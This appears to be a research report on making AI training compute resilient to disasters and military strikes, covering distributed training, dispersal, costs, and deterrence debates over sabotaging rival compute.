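| Idle reserve | Full price of the equipment | Produces nothing until a disaster happens |
| User services and smaller experiments | Little beyond planning and drills | Users lose service, and the chips may be scattered |
| Contract with another cloud | Standby fee | The provider may not have a large enough block |
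| Reserve shared with other companies | A share of the equipment | Several members may need it at once |

An owner can run experiments on reserve capacity if staff can stop them at short notice. Large cloud companies already have some of the tools for this. Microsoft says the network between its Fairwater sites lets it assign different kinds of AI work to different sites as needs change.

Renting replacement GPUs may be difficult in an emergency. *CrossPipe* (2025) notes that cloud customers often can't get a large block of GPUs in one region and have to combine several regions. A useful standby contract names the machines and sets a deadline for the provider to clear other customers off them. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers, so it took control of hardware*, OpenAI turned to renting sites after failing to finance its own on competitive terms, and it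 buys chips from several makers. That could give it more places to restart a run, but not all would have matching chips.

Companies that share a reserve split its cost, but more than one may need it at the same time. Suppose five companies each pay a fifth of the price, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing a campus during the same 100 days. If one company loses a campus, there is a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that at least one of the other four loses one too. A war or a grid collapse would raise that chance. The companies would also have to agree on how to keep their model weights secret from each other.

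### When half the accelerators survive

Suppose a company trains on two campuses of 500 megawatts each and expects the run to take 100 days. On day 40 it loses one campus. Its last off-site copy is half a day old, and restarting takes two days. The surviving campus then has to do 60.5 days of work at half speed:

2 + 60.5 ÷ 0.5 = 123 days

The run finishes on day 163, 63 days late.

An idle third campus of the same size would cut the delay to 2.5 days. At Atlanta's prices, it would cost $19 billion to build, or about $10 million a day over five years, so keeping it ready for the 100-day run would cost about $1 billion. If the chance of losing a campus during the run is 10%, the idle campus would save an average of six days. It would pay for itself only if each day of delay costs more than about $165 million, eight times the daily cost of the whole gigawatt of equipment.

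If the company instead borrows 300 megawatts from its user services and experiments, it has 80% of its original capacity:

2 + 60.5 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 78 days

The run finishes about 18 days late. Borrowing machines from other clusters for 76 days costs roughly $450 million if the disaster happens, so a 10% chance of disaster makes the expected cost $45 million. The lost revenue could be higher. Borrowing is still probably the better plan for most companies, and it works best if the machines can join the run without being moved.

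### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) lets distant clusters train one model while exchanging much less data. Each cluster, called a learner, has a full copy of the model. In the original version, the learners trained separately for a number of steps, then all stopped to combine their weights. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sent the weights in smaller pieces while training continued, but a slow or broken learner could still hold up the others.

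Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in April 2026, removes that wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a cycle of five steps.

1. Each learner trains on its own share of the data without waiting for the others.
2. The software divides the weights into 24 fragments. At every step, each learner sends one fragment to a central program called the syncer, so the whole model goes out every 24 steps.
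3. The syncer compares each learner's fragment with the last shared version and combines the changes. If a weight was 1.00 and two equally weighted learners moved it to 1.04 and 1.02, the average change is 0.03. A second optimizer uses that change, along with earlier ones, to decide how far to move the shared weight.
4. The syncer can proceed once a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, has reported. Most of the tests set this at one. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits briefly for more, and it gives more weight to learners that have processed more data.
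5. The syncer sends the new fragment back, and each learner replaces its own version.

In an experiment with two generations of Google's TPU chips, using a quorum of one without the brief wait in step 4 reduced the average score on text tests from 54.4 to 51.4. Adding the wait raised the score to 55.3 without leaving any learner idle. The experiment also suggests that a run can combine different chips, though both generations came from Google.

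A learner that drops out briefly can continue from slightly outdated weights and catch up as new fragments arrive. After a longer absence, it copies the weights and optimizer values from a healthy learner. It stores any updates that arrive during the copying and applies them at the end. The copying may take up to 24 steps, during which the other learners keep training.

The same procedure lets borrowed machines join for part of the day. In tests on a model with two billion parameters, extra machines were available for half of the computation. When the extra machines quadrupled capacity, Decoupled DiLoCo took 38% less time than usual, and conventional training took 20% less. When they increased capacity by only 25%, Decoupled DiLoCo took 10% less time than usual, but conventional training took 7% more because adding machines caused delays.

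### Simulated failures and real tests

The paper simulates clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, that means a failure every 26 seconds. Elastic training drops the group of chips containing the fault and continues with the rest, but the whole run pauses while it reorganizes.

| Method | Goodput with 150,000 chips | Goodput with 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
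| Conventional training without elasticity | 72% | 27% |
| Conventional elastic training | 88% | 58% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners | 98% | 88% |

Google DeepMind's announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares 88% with 27%. The elastic result of 58% is a fairer baseline than 27%, because operators of large clusters already have ways to continue without failed machines.

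The simulation's assumed failure rate is also high. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta had one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, or 5.4 years of running per GPU, when it trained its Muse Wonder models. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 224,000 do in the simulation, and Decoupled DiLoCo's advantage over elastic training would be 10 to 16 percentage points instead of 30. The advantage could be larger than that in practice, because the simulation assumes that reorganizing takes tens of seconds, while Meta has needed up to ten minutes to restart a large run.

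The savings in bandwidth are much larger. The paper calculates the bandwidth needed to train a five-billion-parameter model across eight data centers, with one-second steps and 95% of the time spent computing. Conventional training would need 198 gigabits per second, and Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3. Compressing the updates to four bits per value would reduce the 3.3 to 0.84. In a small test, four-bit compression raised the loss by only 0.09%, but two-bit compression raised it by 32%.

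Quality held up well in small models. A five-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo on a trillion tokens, with failures at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests. Conventional training without failures averaged 70.1 and 58.7. At nine billion parameters and without failures, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 0.2 points higher than conventional training on text and 0.9 lower on images. After further training, the five-billion-parameter model that had trained through failures scored higher than the conventional one in math (28.7 against 23.8) but lower on a test of knowledge (18.3 against 21.4).

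The largest real test used a 12-billion-parameter model and eight learners in four US regions. With connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, training ran at about the same speed as in a single data center, and more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same distances. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved enough bandwidth for conventional training. The model was less than 1% the size of a two-trillion-parameter model, so the quality results may not hold for frontier models.

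### Losing a whole site

The simulated failures were random, independent faults in individual chips, whereas a fire or an attack would take out every chip at one site, perhaps for good. Douillard reports that training continued in tests where entire learners were lost and later rejoined, which is the closest evidence on losing a site. If each site holds one learner, losing a site should affect the remaining learners in a similar way.

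In the cross-country test, three of the eight learners were in the West. Losing all three would leave 62.5% of the capacity, so the remaining work would take 1.6 times as long. The company would avoid a restart, but it would still have to replace the chips or accept the delay.

The syncer is a more serious weakness. It runs on ordinary processors and is divided into one part for each learner. Each part is meant to keep running when its learner fails. The paper describes these machines as highly stable, but doesn't specify which sites host them or describe a standby syncer. If all the parts were in one building, a fire there would stop the learners from combining their work. If each part were next to its learner, losing a site would remove both the learner and the part meant to keep running without it.

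The learners could keep training for a while without the syncer, but their models would diverge. The paper's last resort is to reload a checkpoint that covers the syncer and the working learners. An operator could reduce the risk by keeping a standby syncer at another site, which should be inexpensive because it needs no accelerators.

Spreading a run across sites also makes theft easier, because every site has a readable copy of the whole model. One fragment of a trillion-parameter model is about 83 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. That is more data than RAND's highest security level allows out in a month, so an operator couldn't train this way and stay within that limit.

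### Frontier runs across several sites

Developers have trained some frontier models in more than one data center, but few details are public. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), OpenAI used several data centers for GPT-4.5 and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5, though the distances between the sites aren't public. Epoch AI reports that Google split its Gemini 2.5 run across several nearby buildings. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

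One training job can occupy several data centers on the same grid, according to a paper on power use quoted in Lockwood's *Multicluster training*. A regional blackout could stop all of them.

Microsoft has the clearest plans for training across longer distances. It designed its Fairwater sites to run single large jobs together, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, but that doesn't show a frontier model has trained across them. Other recent runs stayed on one campus. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age*. Meta trained Muse Wonder in linked buildings on its New Albany, Ohio, campus. Lee and colleagues report goodput there above 85% in pretraining (the main stage of training) and above 90% in reinforcement learning.

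Nobody appears to have published the efficiency penalty for an actual frontier run across distant sites, but Epoch AI calculated one for a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Exchanging results at every step would add at most 5% to the training time. The links would need to carry six petabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

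*GeoPipe* (2025) calls dedicated high-bandwidth links between data centers impractical and says that slow shared links substantially degrade training. Its method, tested on 64 Huawei chips in three data centers, is meant for companies that have to share links with other traffic. The two views are compatible, because a network that is cheap for the owner of a 10-gigawatt system could be unaffordable for a company renting a few hundred chips.

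Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses until they need around 10 gigawatts, because multi-site training adds engineering work and links that can fail. Epoch AI's later article *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) says Microsoft, Google and others are already building linked gigawatt-scale sites that could share a training run.

A training run whose sites exchange results at every step stops whenever any site fails, unless the software can drop that site. If each of 23 sites had an independent 1% chance of being destroyed during the run, the chance of losing at least one would be 21%. If only one were lost, each of the other 22 would still have a full copy of the model, and together they would have 96% of the accelerators, assuming the sites were equal in size.

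## Dispersed and mobile compute, and how rivals may respond

Dispersal means dividing capacity among separate sites so that one event can't disable it all. It works less well against a determined enemy than against accidents, because a fire usually destroys one site, while an attacker can choose how many sites to strike and which to strike first. Moving or hiding the computers can help, though both are difficult with large clusters. These measures may also change a rival's decisions.

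### Four ways to place a gigawatt

Suppose a country has one gigawatt of AI computers, and any strike that reaches a cluster destroys it. The country can keep it all on one campus or divide it into ten 100-megawatt clusters. The clusters can stay at fixed sites or move among 30 identical positions, which gives each strike a one-in-three chance of hitting one. In the last row of the table, the attacker has found only two of the ten sites.

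| Arrangement | Capacity left after three strikes | Capacity left after ten strikes |
|---|---|---|
| One campus | None | None |
| Ten fixed sites, all known | 70% | None |
| Ten clusters moving among 30 positions | 90% on average | 67% on average |
| Ten fixed sites, two of them known | 80% | 80% |

Fixed sites help against a small attack but give no protection once the attacker has a weapon for each site. Concealment works best against a large attack, but one leaked map could make hidden sites as vulnerable as known ones.

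### Lessons from missile basing

In the 1970s, US military planners worried that Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos, whose locations the Soviet Union knew. Putting several warheads on each missile made the problem worse. The new American MX missile carried ten, so an attacker could destroy ten warheads by aiming two at its silo. This gave the Soviet Union a reason to strike first and American leaders a reason to launch before they lost their missiles.

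President Carter responded with a plan to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have 23 possible hiding places, and the Soviet Union would have to hit them all to be sure of destroying it. The plan was expensive and unpopular in both states. President Reagan canceled it in 1981, and the United States eventually put 50 MX missiles in existing silos. It also developed a smaller, single-warhead missile for a mobile launcher, but canceled it as the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union did deploy mobile missiles, on trucks and trains.

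A gigawatt campus concentrates great value at a known location, much like a multiple-warhead MX missile in a silo. Dividing that capacity among ten smaller sites reduces what an attacker gains from each strike, as deploying single-warhead missiles does.

### Where the comparison fails

A training cluster has to run all day, using power and giving off heat, whereas a missile can sit idle in its shelter until needed.

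Decoys are much more expensive for compute than for missiles, because a spare position for a cluster needs a substation, coolers and fiber, while an empty missile shelter is mostly concrete. At PitchBook's average construction cost, one spare position for a gigawatt cluster would cost $10.7 billion, or 28% of the cost of a complete campus at Atlanta's prices. Twenty-two spares, the number Carter's plan gave each missile, would cost $235 billion. Each move would also require disconnecting and transporting about 10,000 racks.

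The heat would then show which position was in use. To hide this, the owner would have to heat the empty positions too, and a gigawatt of decoy heat would cost about $438 million a year in electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour.

Large sites are already easy to find. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) uses public data from Epoch AI to show 96 of the largest AI sites, 76 operating and 20 under construction. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and a map they claimed showed the site of Stargate UAE, whose location was not publicly known.

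It is easier to hide what a site is doing than to hide the site itself. Satellite images can show how much cooling a campus has, but not which model it is training or how well the training is going. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will pool its chips into clusters of 100,000 GPUs or more while concealing both its strengths and its weaknesses. A 100,000-GPU cluster using racks like Nvidia's would draw about 140 megawatts. Analysts would probably notice the buildings but could misjudge their purpose.

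### The UAE's reported redesign

The United Arab Emirates may become the first country to redesign a multi-gigawatt AI project because of a war. Its planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati AI company G42, was to cover 10 square miles. On September 11, 2026, Reuters reported that the government was quietly revising the plan after Iran's attacks on the Gulf. The report, published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), relies on six anonymous people, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives briefed on the discussions.

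| Reported change or option | Sources who described it |
|---|---|
| A network of data centers across the country instead of one campus | Four |
| Some facilities underground | Four |
| Drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment | Three |
| First phase continues, with added protection against air attack | Two |
| Facilities for the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains | Two |
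| Blast-resistant concrete, with more backup power and cooling | One |

G42 confirmed none of these changes. It told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the project's "specifics" against security and resilience standards, which leaves room for a redesign. OpenAI, a partner in the first phase, said only that it was making good progress. Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the UAE's technology ministry didn't respond, and SoftBank declined to comment.

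Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and schedules. More than six weeks later, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services as Abu Dhabi* (EconoTimes, 2026) still described a single 5-gigawatt campus. The redesign is therefore best treated as a plan under discussion, though the report of it is credible. It fits a wider change of approach in the country, as *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that parts of Dubai's new airport may go underground too.

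Even if the government adopts the whole redesign, much of the value will stay in one place. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster near an air base that hosts US troops and came under attack during the war. It would hold a fifth of the planned capacity, while each of the other sites would hold a tenth if builders divided the remaining four gigawatts equally among eight of them.

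The UAE is also so small that any two sites would be at most a few hundred kilometers apart, which is good for network links but leaves all of them within range of the same missiles. Spreading the campus out would limit the damage from a few hits like those on Amazon's data centers in March, but a long campaign could still hit every site.

New sites would also need power. At full capacity, the project could use electricity equal to a quarter of current national demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). If every site draws power from one national grid, a grid failure could stop them all.

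The mountain option makes sense for a small part of the project. The UAE is mostly flat desert, but it has mountains in the north and northeast. Computers for military data would probably need far less than a gigawatt, so removing their heat through tunnels would be much easier.

### Containers, buried modules and ships

Containers are the most practical form of movable compute. Armada, a US company, makes a 1.77-megawatt unit called Leviathan and has introduced a 10-megawatt one called Orion, according to ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026). Armada says a Leviathan can be running within weeks, move later, and sit beside a gas, solar or nuclear plant. *These data centers can 'plug and play' into power plants* (Plautz, 2025) describes defense and energy as likely uses.

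Supplying a gigawatt would take 565 Leviathans or 100 Orions. At 100 kilowatts per rack, a Leviathan could power about 17 Blackwell racks, or roughly 1,200 GPUs. An Orion could power about 7,200 GPUs, slightly more than Reflection used to train its Beam model. A training run that takes a gigawatt campus 100 days would take one Orion about 27 years and one Leviathan about 155 years.

These units are much better suited to running finished models. A military command post could keep using a model that runs in a container after losing its connection to the outside. The container still can't run the model while it is being moved, and it needs power and cooling wherever it arrives.

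Armada and Traysar, a company that builds underground infrastructure for the US military, want to bury such modules. Traysar has a truck-mounted drilling rig for the job, but the project is still a proposal. The companies say the modules could keep running when surface infrastructure fails, and they plan to study a network of buried sites so that critical work never depends on a single site.

Burying a small module is much easier than burying a campus. With ordinary dry coolers, 10 megawatts of computers need about 280 square meters of air intakes, while a Leviathan module needs about 50. An owner could split those 50 square meters among several places and disguise the openings. The module would still need its own generator and fuel to keep running if the grid failed.

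Ships can move farther and have plenty of cold water. The largest container ships have main engines of roughly 60 to 80 megawatts, so a gigawatt would take the full engine power of 13 to 17 ships. They would also burn fuel constantly, and a large ship at sea is hard to hide from radar and satellites.

Floating data centers that make their own power are at an earlier stage. AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Panthalassa has raised $250 million for wave-powered data centers in the Pacific. At Atlanta's prices, that would buy only about 6.6 megawatts of data center capacity, including the computers. A vessel far from shore would also depend on satellite links, so it couldn't join other sites in ordinary training.

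### What dispersal costs

Duplicating equipment across sites adds little to the total cost. Suppose a gigawatt of computers needs 100 generators of 10 megawatts, and each generator fails independently and is out of action 1% of the time. A single campus with four spares would be short of power 0.4% of the time. Ten separate sites with one spare each would each be short 0.5% of the time, but a shortage at one site would affect only a tenth of the computers. The ten sites would need six more generators than the single campus. If generators cost $5 billion per gigawatt, those six would add about $300 million, less than 1% of the price of the campus.

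If all ten sites use the same transformer design, they can share a spare, but a flaw in that design could affect every site. If the designs differ, each site needs its own spare or must wait years for a replacement.

Guarding many sites is cheap, but defending them against air attack is expensive. Twelve guards and administrators at each of ten sites would cost $18 million a year at the salaries assumed earlier, which is less than the daily cost of a gigawatt of equipment. An air defense battery protects only the area around it, so ten sites far apart need several batteries, where one campus might need only one. A country with few interceptors could reasonably prefer a concentrated, well-defended campus.

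The risk of theft also grows with the number of sites. At the 1% chance per site assumed earlier, ten sites with readable copies of the model have a 9.6% chance of at least one theft. Connecting the sites probably slows training only slightly for a company that can afford its own fiber. Epoch AI estimates that it adds at most 5% to training time.

Dispersed sites still rely on the same suppliers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that Taiwan does most of the fabrication and packaging of AI chips and that moving this work to the United States would take years. It also warns that foreign suppliers could hide backdoors in data center components. A backdoor in a part used at every site could disable all of them, and losing the chip factories would leave them all without replacements.

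### A model of strikes on compute

A 2026 model estimates how much attacks on AI compute would delay American or Chinese progress toward superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. It combines forecasts of chip supply with a model of how quickly better software reduces the compute needed for a given result. It then calculates the delay from removing different shares of a country's compute, with and without damage to chip production.

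In the model, destroying even 90% of a country's existing compute delayed progress surprisingly little, because so much new compute arrives each year. Early damage to chip production caused a far longer delay, but the delay was shorter once the defender had installed most of the chips it needed. Continued attacks that destroyed 90% of new compute every month caused the longest delays. No attack in the last year of development delayed superintelligence by more than three years. The modeler's rough overall range for the delay is one to five years.

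The defender can recover much of the loss by pooling the computers that survive. Suppose the leading lab has 20% of the country's compute before an attack that destroys 90% of everyone's. The lab is left with 2% of the original total. If the government then gives it nine tenths of all surviving compute, as in the model, it has 9%. If the attack destroyed only half of the country's compute, the same policy would give the lab 45%, more than twice what it started with. In the model, pooling nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centers and chip production.

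These results depend on the defender continuing to race and spending whatever it takes to build on schedule. The modeler acknowledges that attacks could scare off private investors. New chips also need transformers and switchgear, which can take years to replace, so a country that lost them too might recover more slowly than the model suggests. Pooling the surviving chips could also work less well than the arithmetic implies, because they would be scattered and of different types.

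The finding that strikes delay progress without stopping it seems more reliable than the exact length of the delay. Software improvements and the people who know how to make more of them survive the loss of a building.

### The case for deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep any country from racing to superintelligence. The first country to get there might lose control of the system. If it kept control, it could become too strong for even nuclear-armed rivals to resist, according to Wildeford's summary of the argument in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rivals would therefore disrupt the project before it succeeded, starting with covert action or cyberattacks and resorting to physical attacks if those failed. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this mutual assured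 AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

The threat is credible only while data centers stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to stay vulnerable because the data centers of a crash US program would be easy to detect and target. They cite the cost of hardening a frontier data center as one reason not to start such a program. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend building AI infrastructure far from cities, making data centers more transparent and agreeing on clear steps of escalation.

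In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument into three claims, using the example of a Chinese response to an American lead. He estimates a roughly 70% chance that China will expect superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that, if so, it will use sabotage to delay US development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The combined probability is about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's judgment, but they illustrate how a plausible argument can be unlikely to hold when it depends on several claims all being true.

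### How bunkers could undermine it

Hardened sites could undermine the third claim. Delaney notes that the United States might keep racing under attack if it could train in underground data centers or across many sites. He mainly counters that compute is currently centralized and that hardening it would take enough time and money for China to catch up. This argument is fair for bunkers, which take years to build, but weaker for dispersal, since companies are already building linked campuses for commercial reasons.

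Slow construction could also prompt a rival to attack early. The rival can watch a mountain site for years before it opens, and if it believes the finished site will be beyond its reach, it may decide to attack while it still can.

Bunkers could also lead rivals to plan larger attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone. That would be dangerously unstable because a missile strike risks nuclear escalation. Delaney describes a still larger response to hardened or dispersed compute, in which a rival sets off a nuclear explosion at high altitude. Experts disagree about how much damage the electromagnetic pulse would do, but it would affect civilians across the whole country as well as data centers.

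*Against racing to AGI* also predicts that better algorithms and distributed training will eventually make large data centers unnecessary. A deterrent that relies on large, visible targets may then stop working, even if nobody builds bunkers to protect them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a sabotage regime can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it, though countries could deliberately increase both abilities. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that seeing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Hidden sites would make it harder still, and a government that can't tell what a rival has built underground may assume the worst.

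### Why survivable compute might calm a crisis

The opposite argument comes from the missile debate. Suppose two rivals each keep all their AI compute on one campus. In a crisis, each can cripple the other's compute with a single attack and fears losing its own if it waits, so both have a reason to strike first. If each has ten well-protected sites instead, a surprise attack gains much less and still risks a war.

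Leaders who expect their compute to survive also have more time to check whether an alarm is real, and less reason to rush a training run or use a dangerous model before they lose it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that such threats are self-defense, because a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself be an act of war. Better engineering can't settle this disagreement about which act starts the conflict.

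The missile comparison supports survivable compute only in part. Missiles that can survive an attack deter one by making retaliation possible, and both sides can tolerate them as long as nobody fires, whereas a cluster that survives an attack continues training. Resilience on both sides should reassure a rival that mainly fears an attack on its own computers. But if the rival fears what the other side's cluster will produce, resilience removes its least violent way of stopping the project.

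How rivals respond to a hardened site depends as much on its purpose as on its strength. Iran attacked Gulf states that host US forces in retaliation for American and Israeli airstrikes, so protecting data centers there would not weaken a bargain over superintelligence. Hardening a secret site built to reach superintelligence first would be much more provocative, even if the physical protection were the same.

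Delaney recommends that people who want sabotage to remain possible favor remote sites and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, while those who prefer an American lead should harden data centers and invest in distributed training. He recommends research on verification to both groups. Inspectors could, for example, confirm that a protected site is serving users or staying within an agreed limit on training. Inspections would also reveal the site's location and layout to a rival, which the owner would have to accept.

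## How much protection is worth buying

An owner deciding how much protection to buy can use a simple rule. A measure is worth buying if it costs less than the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of the event:

Cost < probability × loss prevented

A protective measure's break-even probability is its cost divided by the loss it would prevent. The measure is worth buying if the owner thinks the event it protects against is more likely than that.

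### A worked example

Suppose the owner of a large AI site is considering hardening it against a military strike. Every input here is assumed:

- The site costs $40 billion (assumed).
- A strike would cost the owner $20 billion without hardening (assumed) and $10 billion with it (assumed).
- The hardening costs $2 billion (assumed).
- It would also prevent $50 billion of losses to the public (assumed), such as lost services and damage to other businesses.

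For the owner alone, the break-even probability is:

$2 billion ÷ $10 billion = 20%

Counting the public loss as well, it is:

$2 billion ÷ ($10 billion + $50 billion) ≈ 3.3%

These are chances over the site's whole life. Over five years, 20% is about 4.4% a year and 3.3% is about 0.7% a year.

The result is sensitive to the guesses. If hardening prevented only $5 billion of the owner's loss, the owner's figure would double to 40%. If it prevented $10 billion of public losses instead of $50 billion, the combined figure would be 10%. The rule also treats one $20 billion loss as no worse than twenty losses of $1 billion, so a company that a single strike could bankrupt should be willing to pay more than the rule would justify.

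Protective measures also overlap. Once hardening has cut the loss to $10 billion, another $2 billion measure that halves the remaining loss would save only $5 billion in a strike, so it is worth buying only if the chance of a strike is at least 40%.

### What a gigawatt costs

The assumed $40 billion is close to current estimates for one gigawatt. 东方财富网's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026) reports figures from the research firm Bernstein for a site using Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell.

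| Part of the site | Cost per gigawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Racks, including chips, memory and networking | $26.8 billion | 68% |
| Land and buildings | $4.5 billion | 11% |
| Power equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| Cooling | $1.8 billion | 5% |
| Other electrical and mechanical equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| Total | $39.5 billion | 100% |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives $38 billion per gigawatt, $26 billion for computing equipment and $12 billion for construction. Epoch AI applies this rate to every site, so its $24.1 billion estimate for Microsoft's Atlanta campus reflects a general average, not Microsoft's actual spending. Epoch AI's and Bernstein's totals are also further apart than they appear, because Epoch AI counts a gigawatt of computing equipment, while Bernstein counts a gigawatt for the whole site, including cooling. Measured Bernstein's way, Epoch AI's figure is typically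 about $30 billion.

Prices also change quickly. In June 2026, Bernstein estimated that a Rubin site would cost about $47 billion, before it lowered its assumptions about memory prices and storage. In 2025, Nvidia gave a range of $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

### What a month's delay costs

Estimates of the cost of a month's delay vary by a factor of more than 20, mainly because they measure different people's losses. The table scales each estimate to a gigawatt. The first and fifth rows come from occamedge's *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma*, the second from Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled*, the third from ambitioncapital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, the fourth from Epoch AI, and the last two from Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026).

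| What the estimate measures | Cost per gigawatt per month |
|---|---|
| Rent to the developer | About $150 million |
| Delay to a 60-megawatt facility, scaled up | About $240 million |
| Lost lifetime value of a 100-megawatt site, scaled up | About $460 million |
| Owning and running the site | About $0.7 billion |
| Revenue from AI services | $0.7–0.9 billion |
| Computing sold on contracts of five years or more | About $0.8 billion to just under $1.7 billion |
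| Computing sold on contracts of three to six months | About $3.3 billion |

Several of these figures are rough and come from investment newsletters. The $0.7 billion figure for owning and running the site is the most useful for estimating the cost of an outage, because the owner has already bought the chips. A delay before the site opens may cost less, since the owner can postpone buying the chips.

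Delay can cost more than the protection. If the $2 billion of hardening in the example delayed the site by three months, at a cost of $0.7 billion a month, its full cost would be $4.1 billion and the owner's break-even probability would rise to 41%. At $3.3 billion a month, the full cost would be almost $12 billion, which is more than the $10 billion the hardening could save, so the owner shouldn't buy it even if a strike were certain.

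Some customers still accept a delay for reliability. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) describes a planned 2.67-gigawatt campus in West Texas that will start receiving power in 2028 instead of 2027. Its developer allowed extra engineering time to reach the 99.999% reliability (about five minutes of downtime a year) that Microsoft requires. At a monthly rent of $150 million per gigawatt, the developer would lose about $400 million for each month of delay. Microsoft made the opposite choice in Atlanta, where the GPUs have no backup power.

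### How aging chips change the answer

Chips lose value much faster than buildings. According to 东方财富网, Google writes off its servers over six years, Amazon over five, and Microsoft over two to six. If $26.8 billion of racks lose their value evenly over five years, they are worth $10.7 billion after three. If the $10 billion that hardening saves in the example were all chips, hardening would save only $4 billion after three years, and the break-even probability would be 50%.

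Replacement hardware also improves over time. Bernstein estimated in June, according to Wallstreetcn's summary, that a Rubin rack has 3.5 times the computing power of a Blackwell rack. Bernstein's October prices were $7.52 million for a Rubin rack and $4.13 million for a Blackwell rack. At those prices, an owner who lost a Blackwell rack could buy the same computing power in Rubin racks for about $2.1 million, roughly half the price of another Blackwell rack.

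A site's lead over rival sites shrinks even faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. At that pace, a record-setting site would have less than a tenth of the record capacity two years later.

These trends weaken the case for armoring old chips, but a strike would still deprive the owner of the site until replacements arrive, and new chips can't run without a working power transformer. Protection built into the power system or the building can also serve several generations of chips, as long as each new generation fits. An owner should therefore be more willing to protect long-lived equipment that is slow to replace than chips near the end of their useful life.

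### Comparing the measures

The costs below are for a one-gigawatt campus and are one-off unless marked otherwise. Some depend on assumed prices, and several of the measures have not been demonstrated at this scale.

| Measure | Threats covered | Money cost | Energy cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup power | Grid outages and equipment failures | About $500 million (assumed rate) | UPS losses of 3–4% of the load | Fires or floods that reach both systems |
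| On-site gas plant | Long grid outages, loss of a main transformer | About $5 billion | Unknown compared with grid power | Loss of a single pipeline |
| Separate fiber route | Cable cuts | Unknown | Unknown, probably small | Hidden shared ducts |
| Concrete shelters for ten transformers | Drones and debris | About $30 million at Ukraine's lower price | Unknown, probably small | Missile hits, and damage to halls or coolers |
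| Walls and barriers | Ground attacks and near misses | $535–750 million | Unknown, probably small | Hits on roofs and coolers |
| Air defense | Drones, and missiles if the military helps | About $3 million per Patriot missile, with the full system unknown | Unknown, probably small | Large attacks |
| Underground halls | Drones and many missiles | $3–4.3 billion extra | About 3 MW for every 10 m of pumping height | Power and cooling on the surface, blocked tunnels |
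| EMP shielding | E1 | Under $380 million for 30 dB, up to $1.9 billion for 80 dB | Unknown | Long blackouts, and no public tests on AI racks |
| Blocking devices for ten transformers | Solar storms and E3 | $10 million (assumed price) | Unknown, probably small | Regional blackouts |
| Frequent checkpoints | Routine hardware failures | Unknown | About 10% of cluster time, with a failure every 18 minutes | Loss of the whole site |
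| Off-site copies with a split key | Loss of the training state | About $5.5 million a year | Unknown, probably small | No replacement accelerators |
| Accelerators borrowed from other work | Loss of one campus | About $450 million if used for 76 days | Little beyond normal use | Lost user services, mismatched chips |
| Ten separate sites | Fires and small attacks | About $300 million for generators, with land and fiber unknown | Up to 5% more training time | Large attacks, shared grids and theft |

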